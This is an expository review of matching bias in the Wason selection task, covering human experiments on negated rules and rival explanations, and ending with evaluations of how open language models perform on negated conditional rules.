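The theory's most distinctive prediction is that people will choose different cards if the frequencies change, even if the wording of the rule stays the same. An experiment published by Kirby in 1994 supports this. People checked whether a computer had made mistakes in printing cards with a number from 0 to 1,000 on one side and a plus or a minus on the other. When the rule was that a card with a 0 has a plus, 49% turned the minus. When the rule was that a card with any number from 1 to 1,000 has a plus, 73% did. Both rules mention the plus but not the minus, so matching does not explain the change. According to the theory, a card that could refute the rule is more useful to turn when the antecedent is common, because an exception is then more likely to turn up. The theory also predicts fewer choices of the plus, and these fell from 60% to 41%. In two further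 experiments, the rise for the minus recurred but the fall for the plus did not.

Other attempts had mixed results. Oaksford, Chater and Grainger (1999), in *Probabilistic Effects in Data Selection*, varied the frequencies of both parts of the rule in four experiments. In the first, 128 people tested everyday rules, such as one that politicians have been to private schools. The trends were in the predicted direction, but even when the consequent was common, people never chose the card that made it false more often than the card that made it true. None of these rules contained a "not", so the card that made the consequent true was also the one the rule named. Oaksford and Chater attribute the result to a lifetime of dealing with rare categories, which is hard to override in one experiment. A tendency to choose whatever the rule names would also produce this result.

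In the same year, Oberauer and two colleagues found the predicted trends in only one of their three experiments and concluded that the theory did not explain the task. Oaksford and Chater replied that people in the other two experiments learned the frequencies in a pack of 1,000 cards but then judged cards from a random sample of about 50, which they might not have thought representative. In *Data selection and natural sampling*, Oaksford and Wakefield (2003) reused the materials without the sampling step and showed people 40 cards one at a time, so that people experienced the frequencies instead of reading about them. All the predicted effects appeared.

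None of these experiments separates rarity from naming as directly as the negations paradigm separates confirming from matching. In ordinary rules the named number is also the rare one, and adding "not" changes neither fact. Separating them requires a rule that names something common. If 90% of cards had a 3, the 3 would be worth almost nothing under "if A then 3" and the 4 would be worth 0.052 bits. Someone looking for information should then prefer the 4, while someone matching should still choose the 3.

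Hiroshi Yama, a Japanese psychologist, varied the size of the consequent's category and the use of negation independently in four experiments published in 2001. Both made a difference. In a review in Japanese, Yama (2002) describes matching bias as a combination of judging named items to be relevant and choosing the more informative data. Evans replied in 2002 that Yama had used an unsuitable matching index. He also objected that Yama's interpretation neglected implicit negation, which had become central to his own explanation by 1998. The second objection has some force. If people match because they don't recognise a 4 as a case of "not 3", an experiment that varies category size doesn't vary the supposed cause. Yet Evans's explanation gives no obvious reason for the effect of size, so Yama's result is still evidence that matching alone doesn't explain people's choices.

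Oaksford and Moussakowski reused Yama's materials in *Negations and natural sampling in data selection* (2004). Their first experiment, with Western participants, replicated his results, which they describe as supporting Evans's heuristics over contrast sets. In the second, people saw 50 cards one at a time, in proportions that reflected the relevant frequencies. Those results supported contrast sets and were inconsistent with the heuristics.

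Judging from these two experiments, people can probably use frequencies once they have experienced them. But nearly all the evidence for matching comes from tasks in which people see four cards at once and have no experience of the pack. With that procedure, even Oaksford and Moussakowski found that naming had the stronger influence. The sequential experiment shows that people can choose informative cards, but it doesn't establish that this is why they match in the usual task.

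Evans, Clibbens and Rood found that explicit negation reduces matching. This is another difficulty for the view, because rewording a card should not change how common its category seems. In *Contrast classes and matching bias as explanations of the effects of negation*, Oaksford (2002) concedes that this is the one major anomaly for his account, but suggests that people may not be interpreting such cards in the normal way. That is possible, since cards don't usually carry descriptions of what they are not. The later finding that some matching survives explicit negation makes the anomaly smaller, because rarity could account for the matching that remains, but it still doesn't explain why explicit negation reduces matching.

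### Whether matching is a mistake

If Oaksford and Chater are right, the typical choice of the A and the 3 is a good answer to a slightly different question from the one the experimenter asked. This defence works only if people think the rule applies beyond the four cards in front of them. If it applies only to those four, the frequencies in a larger pack are irrelevant, and people must turn the A and the 4 to be certain. Several critics, including Wason, have made this objection.

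Oaksford and Chater reply that nobody states a scientific hypothesis about only four objects, and that Wason introduced the task as a model of how people test generalisations. They also cite a 1971 experiment in which people saw both sides of all four cards and described them. Only one person in 30 used an "if" sentence. This makes it plausible that an "if" suggests a wider claim, but it doesn't show that people disregard explicit instructions about four cards. Oaksford and Chater also argue that people can't be reading the rule as limited to the four cards, because they would then give the logical answer. This assumes what is in dispute, since people might read the rule that way and still get the answer wrong.

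A more modest defence of matching doesn't require anyone to calculate information. In 2001 McKenzie and colleagues showed people data on applicants to a selective university and asked them to complete an "if" sentence describing it. When only one applicant had been admitted, and only that applicant had a high test score, people preferred to write that applicants with high scores are accepted. When most had been admitted and few had low scores, people preferred to write that applicants with low scores are rejected. In both cases, they mentioned the rare events. If speakers generally do this, a listener who looks at whatever the rule names will usually be looking at the most informative evidence.

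On this reading, Evans's heuristics and Oaksford and Chater's calculations are compatible, because the heuristics would describe what people do and the calculations would explain why it usually works. Oaksford and Chater themselves describe theirs as a theory of what the mind has to compute, not of the steps it takes to compute it. Matching would then be a reasonable habit that fails in unusual conditions, such as when a rule names something common or when only the four cards on the table matter.

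The defence also applies only to choosing evidence. Someone testing the rule "if A then not 3" has a reason to turn over the 3, because an A on its back would refute the rule. There is no such reason when the instruction is to pick any number except 3, and picking the 3 is then wrong however rare it is.

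## The view that negation changes how people test a rule

A "not" might also change what people try to test. Someone who reads "if A then not 3" may wonder whether an A does go with a 3, and turn over those two cards to find out. They would choose the same cards as someone who ignored the negation, but they would have reasoned about the rule and thought of the A and the 3 as a pair. By contrast, Evans's heuristics make each card seem relevant separately, and Oaksford and Chater's model gives each card its own value.

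### Testing the opposite rule

Evans and David Over developed this idea in their 2004 book *If*. As Stahl and colleagues describe it, people who read an affirmative rule work out what it predicts and check the cards for violations. If they find none, they accept the rule. When the rule contains a "not", many people test the opposite rule in the same way instead. If they find no violations, they accept the opposite rule and reject the one the experimenter gave them.

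Most people take the opposite of "if X then Y" to be "if X then not Y". They therefore take the opposite of "if A then not 3" to be "if A then 3", since the two negations cancel out. They then turn the cards they usually turn for "if A then 3", which are the A and the 3, or the A alone. The two rules aren't strictly opposites, because neither would be broken if no card had an A. But switching rules doesn't mislead people here, since the A and the 3 are also the cards that could break "if A then not 3".

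The switch can't explain matching under every rule. The opposite of "if not A then 3" is "if not A then not 3". Someone who tested this opposite rule by turning the cards that fit it would choose the B and the 4, neither of which appears in the original rule.

### Misjudging what the rule excludes

Oaksford and Stenning had suggested in 1992 that people make sense of such a rule by building the pairs it prescribes. For "if not A then 3", people gather all the letters other than A and pair each of them with a 3. The A is the only letter left without a 3, so they wrongly conclude that an A must not go with a 3. They then turn over the A and the 3 to look for this supposed violation. Some people in Evans's 1972 experiment made this mistake when they offered an A with a 3 as a case that breaks the rule.

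In effect, these people have added the inverse of the rule, formed by negating both of its parts. The inverse of "if not A then not 3" is "if A then 3", which again leads to the A and the 3. If people sometimes take the inverse and sometimes switch to the opposite, they can reach the same rule from any of the four.

| Rule given | Steps | Rule tested |
|---|---|---|
| If A then 3 | None | If A then 3 |
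| If A then not 3 | Switch to the opposite | If A then 3 |
| If not A then 3 | Switch to the opposite, then take the inverse | If A then 3 |
| If not A then not 3 | Take the inverse | If A then 3 |

Margolis suggested instead in 1987 that people often take "if A then 3" to mean "if 3 then A" as well, but are less likely to reverse a rule with a single "not", such as reading "if A then not 3" as "if not 3 then A". This could explain why few people turn the 4 under "if A then not 3", but not why so many turn the 3.

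### Explicit negation with a larger sample

The wording of the cards has no obvious role in any of these accounts, so the result Evans, Clibbens and Rood obtained with explicit negation counted against every account. But that result came from 32 people. Stahl and colleagues, who knew of no replication, repeated the test in their Experiment 2.

They recruited volunteers online, as in their first experiment, and gave each person one task. They randomly assigned people to eight groups, one for each combination of the four rules and two kinds of card. They told participants that each card described a pair, with information about the letter on one side and the number on the other. The explicit cards were worded like those used in 1996, and the implicit cards had descriptions such as "the letter B".

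Stahl, Klauer and Erdfelder used the wrong version of the data file in their original article and published a correction after Johnson-Laird spotted the discrepancies. The corrected data cover 2,661 people in groups of 300 to 351. With implicit negation, the matching index was .16 for the letters and .20 for the numbers. With explicit negation, the effects were small, at .05 and .10, but both were significantly above zero (t = 2.61 and t = 4.41).

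The table shows the percentages of people who turned each number card.

| Rule | 3, implicit | Other number, implicit | 3, explicit | Other number, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If A then 3 | 50 | 26 | 39 | 27 |
| If A then not 3 | 44 | 18 | 39 | 30 |
| If not A then 3 | 46 | 32 | 46 | 29 |
| If not A then not 3 | 48 | 34 | 41 | 40 |

The explicit wording almost removed the lead of the 3 under "if not A then not 3" but made no real difference under "if not A then 3". Some of this variation may be due to chance.

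The correction matters more than Stahl and colleagues suggest when they say it leaves their conclusions unaffected. In 2008 they gave the explicit indices as .12 and .17 and wrote that about two-thirds of the matching remained. On the corrected figures, about a third remains for the letters and half for the numbers. Explicit negation still didn't eliminate matching, but it removed at least half of the effect, which is substantial support for Evans's explanation.

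The index fell in Experiment 2 because people chose different cards when the negation was explicit. Turning all four cards would also have lowered the index, but the share of people who did this was about 4% with either wording. The average number of cards turned was also nearly the same, at 1.65 with implicit negation and 1.67 with explicit negation.

### Why the 1996 experiment could have missed the effect

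Stahl and colleagues calculated the statistical power of the 1996 experiment, which is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. They measured effect size by dividing the average matching score by the standard deviation of people's scores. On the corrected figures, the effect size is about .07 for the letters and .12 for the numbers. With 32 people, the chance of a significant result would be only 10% for the letters and 16% for the numbers. The original article had put these chances at 19% and 34%. To have an 80% chance, a study like Experiment 2 would need about 1,200 people for the letters and 420 for the numbers.

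The calculation somewhat understates the 1996 experiment's chances of detecting the effect, because its 32 participants each did four tasks and the online volunteers did only one. Combining four answers reduces the noise in each person's score. If a person's four answers were unrelated, the effect size would double, and the chances of detecting it would be roughly 20% and 40%. The experiment would still have been more likely to miss the effect than to find it, so the two results are compatible.

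### Whether people choose the cards one by one

Klauer, Stahl and Erdfelder (2007), in *The Abstract Selection Task*, developed a model that can test whether people judge each card separately. It uses all 16 possible combinations of cards, including none and all four, and treats each answer as coming from one of two routes.

On the guessing route, each card has a fixed probability of being turned, whatever the person does with the others. This route includes plain guessing, Evans's heuristics, and any calculation of each card's value separately from the others.

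On the reasoning route, people interpret the rule and turn the cards from which they can infer something about the other side. Someone who reads "if A then 3" in one direction infers that there should be a 3 behind the A, and turns only the A. Someone who reads it in both directions also infers an A behind the 3, and turns both. A few people also think about what might be on the hidden sides. They may realise that an A behind the 4 would break the rule, and turn the 4 too.

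Klauer and colleagues compared six models on 18 data sets, almost all with at least 300 people. The model with only separate choices did worst on every one, even after a correction that favours simpler models. The model with both routes did best overall and was statistically compatible with 16 of the 18 data sets.

Stahl and colleagues then applied these models to their first experiment and to the implicit and explicit halves of their second. The model with only separate choices failed badly on all three sets of data. The model with both routes came much closer but still failed. When they added the switch to the opposite rule, the model fitted all three sets (p = .70, .11 and .13, where a value below .05 would mean failure). About 75% of answers came from the reasoning route. The probabilities on the guessing route barely changed from rule to rule, so almost all of the matching in the model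 comes from reasoning.

The model's estimates of how often people on the reasoning route switched in Experiment 2 are as follows.

| Rule | Implicit negation | Explicit negation |
|---|---|---|
| If A then 3 | 0% | 14% |
| If A then not 3 | 93% | 63% |
| If not A then 3 | 66% | 34% |
| If not A then not 3 | 12% | 20% |

People mostly switched to testing a different rule when the original rule had a single "not". If one "not" triggers the switch, it is unclear why two wouldn't. The model's results also showed a tendency to infer the inverse for rules that begin "if not A", as Oaksford and Stenning's proposal would suggest. The drop with explicit negation on the cards is harder to explain, because the wording of the cards shouldn't affect which rule people decide to test.

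These percentages were also inferred from the cards people chose, since nobody asked them which rule they were testing. Stahl and colleagues added the switch after the earlier version had failed. The final model used about 50 adjustable numbers to fit 60 independent frequencies, so it had a lot of freedom to match the data. Its good fit shows that the switch is a possible explanation but is not strong evidence that people do switch.

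### Which cards people turn together

The raw answers are evidence that doesn't depend on the model. The number card that could falsify the rule is the 4 for "if A then 3" and the 3 for "if A then not 3". The table shows how many people in Experiment 2 turned only the A and this card, and how many turned only this card.

| Rule and cards | People | With the A | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| If A then 3, implicit | 351 | 20 | 18 |
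| If A then not 3, implicit | 343 | 111 | 20 |
| If A then 3, explicit | 326 | 22 | 8 |
| If A then not 3, explicit | 348 | 76 | 18 |

With implicit negation, adding "not" made the pair more than five times as common and had almost no effect on choices of the number card alone. A comparison that includes every combination gives a similar result. The share of people who turned the falsifying number rose from 18% to 47% among those who turned the A, but fell from 44% to 36% among those who didn't. If the "not" simply made the 3 more attractive to everyone, the share should have risen in both groups.

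This is good evidence against the idea that everyone judges the cards separately with the same probabilities. As in the first experiment, though, two groups of people who respond differently could produce the same pattern. Those who left the A may have paid little attention to the rule, while the others may still have judged the A and the 3 separately.

### The meta-analysis of 228 experiments

In *The Wason Selection Task*, Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017) tested whether people choose each card separately, using data from 228 experiments, 104 of them with abstract rules. They measured how unpredictable the answers were in each experiment, in bits. A program then simulated each experiment 10,000 times, choosing each card independently but as often overall as people had chosen it. If people choose certain cards together, their real answers should be more predictable than the simulated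 ones.

For abstract rules, the real answers averaged 1.32 bits and the simulated ones 1.42. The real answers also had lower values than the simulated ones for everyday rules and for rules about what people may or must do. For example, for the 351 people in Experiment 2 who saw "if A then 3" with implicit negation, Ragni and colleagues calculated 2.8 bits for the real answers and an average of 3.13 for the simulated ones. None of the 10,000 simulations gave a value as low as the real one.

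The full meta-analysis appeared in 2018. Its abstract, reproduced by Khemlani (2018) in *50 years of the selection task*, reports that each person's card choices also depended on one another in the 99 experiments used for this test. The researchers concluded that the results ruled out most of the 15 rival theories. They preferred an updated version of Johnson-Laird and Wason's 1970 theory of insight, in which intuition leads people to examples of the rule and deliberation leads them to possible counterexamples. The remaining rival, the model by Klauer and colleagues, fitted less well.

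David Kellen and Klauer disagreed, arguing in an abstract quoted in *Ragni and Johnson-Laird ask* (2020) that some of the tests used in the meta-analysis are poor at separating the theories. They also argued that the updated insight model often fails to fit the data and that different settings of the model can produce the same predictions. Ragni and Johnson-Laird replied that the rival model uses more adjustable numbers than theirs, some of which only describe guesses, and that older evidence refutes it.

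This dispute is mostly about rules without a "not", so it has limited bearing on matching. But according to the supplement to the 2018 paper, *On selecting evidence to test hypotheses*, a "not" in the consequent leads more people to choose the falsifying cards, while a "not" in the antecedent only makes the answers more varied. Experiment 2 supports the first claim. With implicit negation, the share choosing exactly the falsifying pair rose from 6% under "if A then 3" to 32% under "if A then not 3". The second claim is incomplete, because under both rules that begin "if not A", people still turned the named number 14 percentage points more often than the other one.

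### What remains of the three explanations

Of the three explanations, only Evans's clearly predicted weaker matching with explicit negation. His stronger claim, that relevance alone determines the choice of each card, now looks wrong. The supplement to the meta-analysis quotes his 2006 view that "for most participants, the analytic system is actively engaged on this task". The heuristics he proposed could still influence which cards people think about before they reason.

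Rarity could still account for some of the matching that remains when negation is explicit, and Oaksford and Moussakowski's sampling experiment is still good evidence that people can respond to frequency. But according to the supplement, neither that study nor Yama's varied negation in the antecedent. Stahl and colleagues also found that Oaksford and Chater's model did not fit the 16 combinations, and earlier versions that allowed cards to be chosen together had failed too. These failures are only moderate evidence against the theory, because another version might fit better.

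The most direct explanation of why people choose the A and the 3 together is that they switch to the opposite rule. This is consistent with the finding that some matching remains when negation is explicit, but it doesn't explain why so much of it disappears. Probably no single explanation is enough. Some people may fail to see that a 4 is a case of "not 3", while others may understand the cards but test a different rule from the one they were given.

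An experiment could distinguish between the three explanations by varying the wording of the cards in a pack where the named number is common. Suppose people first look through a large pack in which 10% of cards have an A and 90% have a 3. They then test "if A then not 3" on four cards with either implicit or explicit negation. By the calculation used earlier, turning the 4 would provide about 0.76 bits and turning the 3 only 0.05. All three explanations predict that people will turn the A, but their predictions for the number cards differ.

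| Explanation | Implicit negation | Explicit negation |
|---|---|---|
| Named items seem relevant | The 3 | No preference |
| People choose informative cards | The other number | The other number |
| People test the opposite rule | The 3, together with the A | The 3, together with the A |

Each person should do many such tasks with different letters and numbers, because one answer isn't enough to show a tendency. Researchers could then check whether the same person tends to turn both the A and the 3 or neither.

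## Whether language models show matching bias in the four-card task

In results so far, matching bias in the four-card task varies between language models. Several models show it more strongly than people do. Reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer, show almost no matching bias on abstract rules, though one small reasoning model showed it on rules about what people must do.

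The best evidence comes from *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which Abe, Ozeki and colleagues presented in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference. They used the negations paradigm, which can distinguish matching from a search for confirmation.

### Nine models and 160 problems

Half of the problems had deontic rules, which say what someone must or must not do, such as "if the lamp is on, then the visitor must enter the room". The other half had descriptive rules, which say what is the case, such as "if a number is prime, then the opposite side has a lowercase letter". For each type, Abe and colleagues began with 20 affirmative rules and added "not" by hand to the antecedent, the consequent or both, which gave 20 problems for each of the four rule forms. They negated obligations by turning them into prohibitions ("must not enter").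 They left out permissions because nobody can break a rule that merely allows the visitor to enter, so no card would need turning.

They tested nine models that anyone can download, four of them reasoning models. The number in each name below is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The prompt asked which cards to flip and told the model to flip no more than necessary. An answer counted as correct only if it gave both falsifying cards and no others. In the basic test, the reasoning models could write at length before answering, while the others had to answer at once.

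| Model | Deontic rules, % correct | Descriptive rules, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (reasoning) | 68 | 40 |
| gpt-oss-120b (reasoning) | 100 | 70 |
| Qwen3 14B (reasoning) | 98 | 53 |
| Qwen3 32B (reasoning) | 99 | 60 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 13 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59 | 29 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 78 | 39 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63 | 53 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 36 | 21 |

Every model did better on the deontic rules, by 5 to 45 percentage points. Even on the descriptive rules, most models scored far higher than people do on the standard puzzle, which people solve less than 10% of the time. This comparison overstates the models' advantage, because the rule in the standard puzzle has no "not", while two of the four rules here mention the falsifying number.

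Abe and colleagues conclude that the errors look more like matching bias than confirmation bias. The card that makes the consequent true is never a right answer, but on deontic rules gpt-oss-20b chose it in 45% and 60% of problems under the two rules that name it, and in only 5% and 10% under the two that don't. Confirmation bias would have led it to choose that card about equally often under all four.

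They checked whether the other models chose a card with a given logical role more often when the rule named it. The models usually did, except for reasoning models on descriptive rules. This comparison shows the direction of the effect, but not its overall size or how the models compare with people.

### The matching index for each model

The paper doesn't report a matching index, but its percentages are enough to calculate one in the same way as for people. The indices that follow are the result of that calculation and not figures from Abe and colleagues. As before, "A" and "3" stand for whatever the rule names. The choices of Gemma 3 27B on descriptive rules give these differences:

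| Rule | Named number, % | Other number, % | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| If A then 3 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| If A then not 3 | 95 | 0 | 95 |
| If not A then 3 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| If not A then not 3 | 65 | 5 | 60 |

The average difference is 71 points, so the index is .71, compared with .25 for the internet volunteers in the first experiment by Stahl and colleagues. The table also shows why the model's accuracy was 39%. It never turned the 4 under "if A then 3", so it got all 20 of those problems wrong. Nearly all its correct answers came from the two rules that name the falsifying number.

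The same calculation gives the following indices for all nine models.

| Model | Deontic rules | Descriptive rules |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (reasoning) | .45 | −.05 |
| gpt-oss-120b (reasoning) | 0 | −.10 |
| Qwen3 14B (reasoning) | 0 | .04 |
| Qwen3 32B (reasoning) | 0 | −.08 |
| Gemma 3 4B | .21 | .40 |
| Gemma 3 12B | .20 | .23 |
| Gemma 3 27B | .11 | .71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | .58 | .34 |
| OLMo 2 32B | .79 | .48 |

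On descriptive rules, which are the closer comparison with the human experiments, four of the five non-reasoning models showed a stronger matching bias than people, and the fifth showed about the same. The reasoning models' indices were near zero. With 20 problems for each rule, the standard error of an index could be as high as .11, so the small negative values may well be due to chance. The values for Gemma 3 27B, OLMo and Llama are much too large to be due to chance.

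Abe and colleagues' conclusion holds for the non-reasoning models and for gpt-oss-20b on deontic rules, but not for reasoning models on descriptive rules, where their errors must have another source. The zeros on deontic rules are weak evidence either way, because a model that answers almost everything correctly has to score close to zero.

The named number's lead was smallest under "if not A then 3" for the volunteers, and also for all five non-reasoning models on descriptive rules. For Llama, the lead reversed to −45 points under that rule, compared with 55, 80 and 45 under the other three. An index of .34 therefore describes Llama less well than it describes a person who leans mildly towards the named number under all four rules.

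For the letters, the indices on descriptive rules were .70 for Gemma 3 4B and .55 for OLMo, compared with .19 for the volunteers. The other seven models ranged from −.11 to .24. Under the rules that begin "if not A", Gemma 3 4B chose the A in 88% of problems and the B in 48%. Most people choose the letters correctly under these rules.

These comparisons with people are rough. Abe and colleagues didn't give their problems to human participants, and their materials differ from those in the human studies. Their cards usually showed an example of what the rule mentioned, such as a violin for "a musical instrument", rather than the exact letter or number in the rule. Some deontic cards spelled out the negation, as in "document not filed", which reduces matching in people. Abe and colleagues didn't vary this wording systematically, so its effect on the models is unknown.

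### Extra cards and an ambiguous prompt

The reasoning models made most of their errors on descriptive rules by turning too many cards. For instance, gpt-oss-120b always turned the card that made the antecedent true and turned the card with the falsifying number in 95% of problems, but only 70% of its answers were correct.

The prompt may be partly responsible. Experimenters normally tell people that every card pairs a letter with a number, one on each side. The example prompt that Abe and colleagues print omits this kind of information. Its rule is that every spiral has a primary colour on the opposite side, and its four cards show a spiral, a triangle, red and green. The expected answer is the spiral and the green card. But the prompt doesn't rule out a spiral on the back of the triangle, which would break the rule because a triangle is not a primary colour. A careful solver would therefore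 turn the triangle too.

One of their example errors fits this reading. The rule is that if a card does not show a musical note, the opposite side does not contain a word for a feeling. The cards are a note, a percent sign, "Sad" and "Fast", and the expected answer is the percent sign and "Sad". Both gpt-oss models also chose "Fast", which was scored as wrong. Their answer was arguably right, because "Fast" is not a musical note, so the rule taken literally applies to that card, and there might be a word for a feeling on the back.

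The wider pattern is similar. For descriptive rules, the table gives the average percentage of problems in which the four reasoning models turned each unnecessary card.

| Rule | Card making the antecedent false | Card making the consequent true |
|---|---|---|
| If A then 3 | 25 | 5 |
| If A then not 3 | 3 | 6 |
| If not A then 3 | 4 | 33 |
| If not A then not 3 | 0 | 53 |

If any symbol can be on either side, the B needs turning under "if A then 3" but not under "if A then not 3", because an A on its back would break only the first rule. Every number card also needs turning under the rules that begin "if not A", because a number is not an A. The extra cards the models turned were mostly these. However, this interpretation also requires turning the A under "if not A then 3", and the models almost never did.

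This would explain the slightly negative indices even if the models have no tendency to avoid named cards. It would also mean that reasoning models are more accurate on descriptive rules than the table shows. An easy way to settle this would be to repeat the test with one added sentence about what is on each side of the cards.

### The effect of examples and written steps

Abe and colleagues also showed the models two solved problems first, one deontic and one descriptive, with answers that differed from those of the test questions. This raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on deontic rules from 68% to 91% and lowered its matching index from .45 to −.06. Since two examples were enough to remove the bias, it is probably not a fixed limit on what the model can work out.

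Asking the non-reasoning models to think step by step had less consistent effects. On descriptive rules, the index rose from .71 to .78 for Gemma 3 27B, from .48 to .56 for OLMo and from .40 to .51 for Gemma 3 4B. It fell from .34 to .08 for Llama and from .23 to −.10 for Gemma 3 12B, but neither became more accurate. Gemma 3 12B's accuracy fell from 29% to 10%, so other errors had replaced matching.

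Writing out steps is therefore not enough to prevent matching. The training that reasoning models receive may explain the difference, but these results can't establish that, because the reasoning and non-reasoning models come from different developers and differ in many other ways. A better comparison would test one model before and after that training.

### The advantage of deontic rules

People also do much better when a rule is about what someone must do. *Evaluating the Deductive Competence of Large Language Models* (Seals and Shalin, 2023) cites the rule that a person drinking beer must be at least 21, for which more than 70% of people pick the correct two cards. This may be because people learn general patterns for reasoning about permission and obligation, or because humans evolved to detect those who take a benefit without meeting its conditions.

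Language models have no evolutionary history of being cheated, so their deontic advantage shows that learning from text can be enough to produce one. It doesn't show that people acquired theirs this way, because people could have an evolved ability and also write text from which a model learns the same pattern.

It is also unclear how much of the models' advantage comes from the word "must". The descriptive rules in Abe and colleagues' problems pair unrelated things, such as multiples of 3 and musical instruments, and the model has to recognise that 9 is a multiple of 3. The deontic rules describe situations that could occur, and their cards nearly repeat the rule's wording. They also leave little doubt about what is on the back of each card, because "sunny" and "guard leaving" clearly belong on different sides. A fairer test would keep the situation and the cards the same and change only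 "the visitor enters" to "the visitor must enter".

Other studies found a smaller advantage or none. Seals and Shalin gave 325 new problems and 25 from earlier work to four models of about 7 billion parameters, and later to others of up to 40 billion. The four main models did better on social rules than on other realistic rules, but they solved only about 30% of the social problems, compared with the 17% expected from choosing two cards at random. It made no difference whether a rule was familiar from everyday life.

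Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, gave seven models the classic four-card task and a version about the postage on letters to the USA. People find the postal version easier, but the models did no better on it. In one answer, Google's Bard correctly explained why it had to check two letters, then chose only one of them. All seven models dated from 2023 or earlier, so the larger advantage in 2026 may reflect better models as well as different problems.

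### Earlier comparisons with human errors

*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022; final version 2024) compared the errors of models and people on the same problems. Both groups had to choose exactly two cards. People did no better than chance overall, though the slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance on realistic rules. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and several versions of Google's PaLM 2, were correct more often than people.

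When the models were wrong, they were less likely than people to choose the A and the 3, two letters, or two numbers. They were more likely to choose a number together with the letter that made the antecedent false. This suggests that the models had less matching bias than people but were more prone to a different error.

That conclusion is less secure than it looks, for three reasons. First, Lampinen and colleagues counted an answer as matching if it consisted of the cards that made the antecedent and the consequent true, but someone seeking confirmation would choose the same cards. Second, allowing only pairs of cards ruled out the A alone, which about a quarter of people chose in the results Manktelow pooled. Third, the models' errors depended on the scoring method. The researchers compared the probability each model assigned to each pair of cards, rather than having it write an answer,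 and corrected for how probable the pair was without the problem. Without this correction, the models' errors were in some cases closer to people's.

Seals and Shalin used the same correction and found another difference between people and models. Almost everyone turns at least one of the two letter cards, whatever the rule is about, but the models often turned neither, and how often varied with the topic and layout of the problem. This weakness had mostly disappeared by 2026. In the basic test by Abe and colleagues, eight of the nine models turned the card that made the antecedent true in at least 70% of the deontic problems and at least 70% of the descriptive ones. The ninth model, OLMo, did so in 68% of the deontic problems and 58% of the descriptive ones.

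### Whether models remember the puzzle

Wason's puzzle appears in textbooks and on many web pages, so a model may repeat the answer from its training data without working it out. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, showed GPT-3 the cards A, K, 4 and 7 with the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. It correctly chose the A and the 7. When they listed the same cards in the order 4, 7, A and K, it chose the A and the K. Both times, it chose the A and the last card in the list. A solver who understood the rule would have chosen the same cards in either order.

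GPT-4 failed a seven-card version of the task described in *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023). The rule was that any card with a multiple of 4 on one side has yellow on the other, and the cards showed 50, 16, red, yellow, 23, green and 30. The right answer is 16, red and green, but GPT-4 chose 16, yellow, 50 and 30. Neither 50 nor 30 is a multiple of 4, so matching alone doesn't explain its answer. The failure suggests that knowing the famous version doesn't guarantee success on a reworded one.

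Success on the original puzzle is therefore weak evidence of reasoning. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) included the classic puzzle in a set of psychology questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten of the paper's questions about beliefs correctly, while the older Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly. The improvement might reflect better reasoning or better recall. *Machine Psychology* (2023) recommends that researchers use tests the models cannot have seen, and notes that models are less likely to have seen problems generated by a program.

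Checking whether a model names the four-card task does little to show whether the task was in its training data, because a model can use material from its training data without naming the source. None of the seven models tested by Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi named the task, though most named the Monty Hall problem at least some of the time.

Negated rules offer a better check. A model that had simply learned to choose the named letter and the unnamed number would be right on "if A then 3" and wrong on the other three rules, with a matching index of 1 for letters and −1 for numbers. None of the nine models came close to this pattern. When the falsifying number was the one named in a descriptive rule, the reasoning models turned it in 70% to 95% of problems, whereas a model that always gave the classic answer would never turn it.

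This protection is only partial. The negated versions have been in print since the 1970s, and Abe and colleagues have put their problems online, where later models may be trained on them. Negated rules also don't protect against copied mistakes. Many accounts of the puzzle report that most people choose the A and the 3. A model that learned this answer and gave it regardless of any "not" would have an index of 1 and would appear to show perfect matching bias.

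### Tests of stronger models

The models in these experiments were weaker than the strongest of 2026, and the closest tests of more capable models use different tasks. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) is based on Wason's earlier puzzle, in which people see the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and try to discover a hidden rule by proposing other triples. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) turns a similar idea into a game and includes GPT-5.2. Both measure whether a model tries only examples that fit its current guess. Neither can detect matching, because the model doesn't know the rule and makes up its own examples, so there are no named and unnamed cards to choose between.

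Unlike the card results, *DERELAB* (2026) includes a comparison between two versions of the same model. It tested confirmation bias in reasoning with rules that allow exceptions and found a significant bias in 17 of 19 tests. The ordinary version of Qwen3-32B was biased when reasoning about what is true by default, but the version that reasons at length had almost no such bias. Because the model is the same, the difference is more likely to come from the reasoning. This makes it more plausible that reasoning also reduces matching bias, though confirmation bias and matching bias are separate and one could change without the other.

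Both Qwen3 models and gpt-oss-120b solved nearly all the deontic problems and showed very little matching on the descriptive ones, so stronger reasoning models will probably show little matching on this task. Longer and less familiar problems might still produce it.

### What would show a shared cause

A similar index doesn't mean that models and people match for the same reason. Lampinen and colleagues suggest two ways models could come to share human errors in reasoning about different kinds of content. Models might copy mistakes from the text people write, or the same habits might help people draw conclusions about familiar situations and help models predict text about them. Both suggestions could apply to matching. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) notes that these effects of content are well established, but the mechanisms behind them are still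 poorly understood.

The results so far count against the simplest mechanism, in which a model picks the card that repeats a word from the rule. Gemma 3 27B chose the violin when the rule mentioned a musical instrument, so it had at least connected the example with the category.

Realistic content generally suppresses matching in people, but its effect varied across the models. The Gemma models matched less on deontic rules, most clearly Gemma 3 27B, whose matching fell from .71 to .11, while Llama, OLMo and gpt-oss-20b matched more. This suggests that matching in those three models has a different cause from matching in people, unless the wording of the cards explains the difference.

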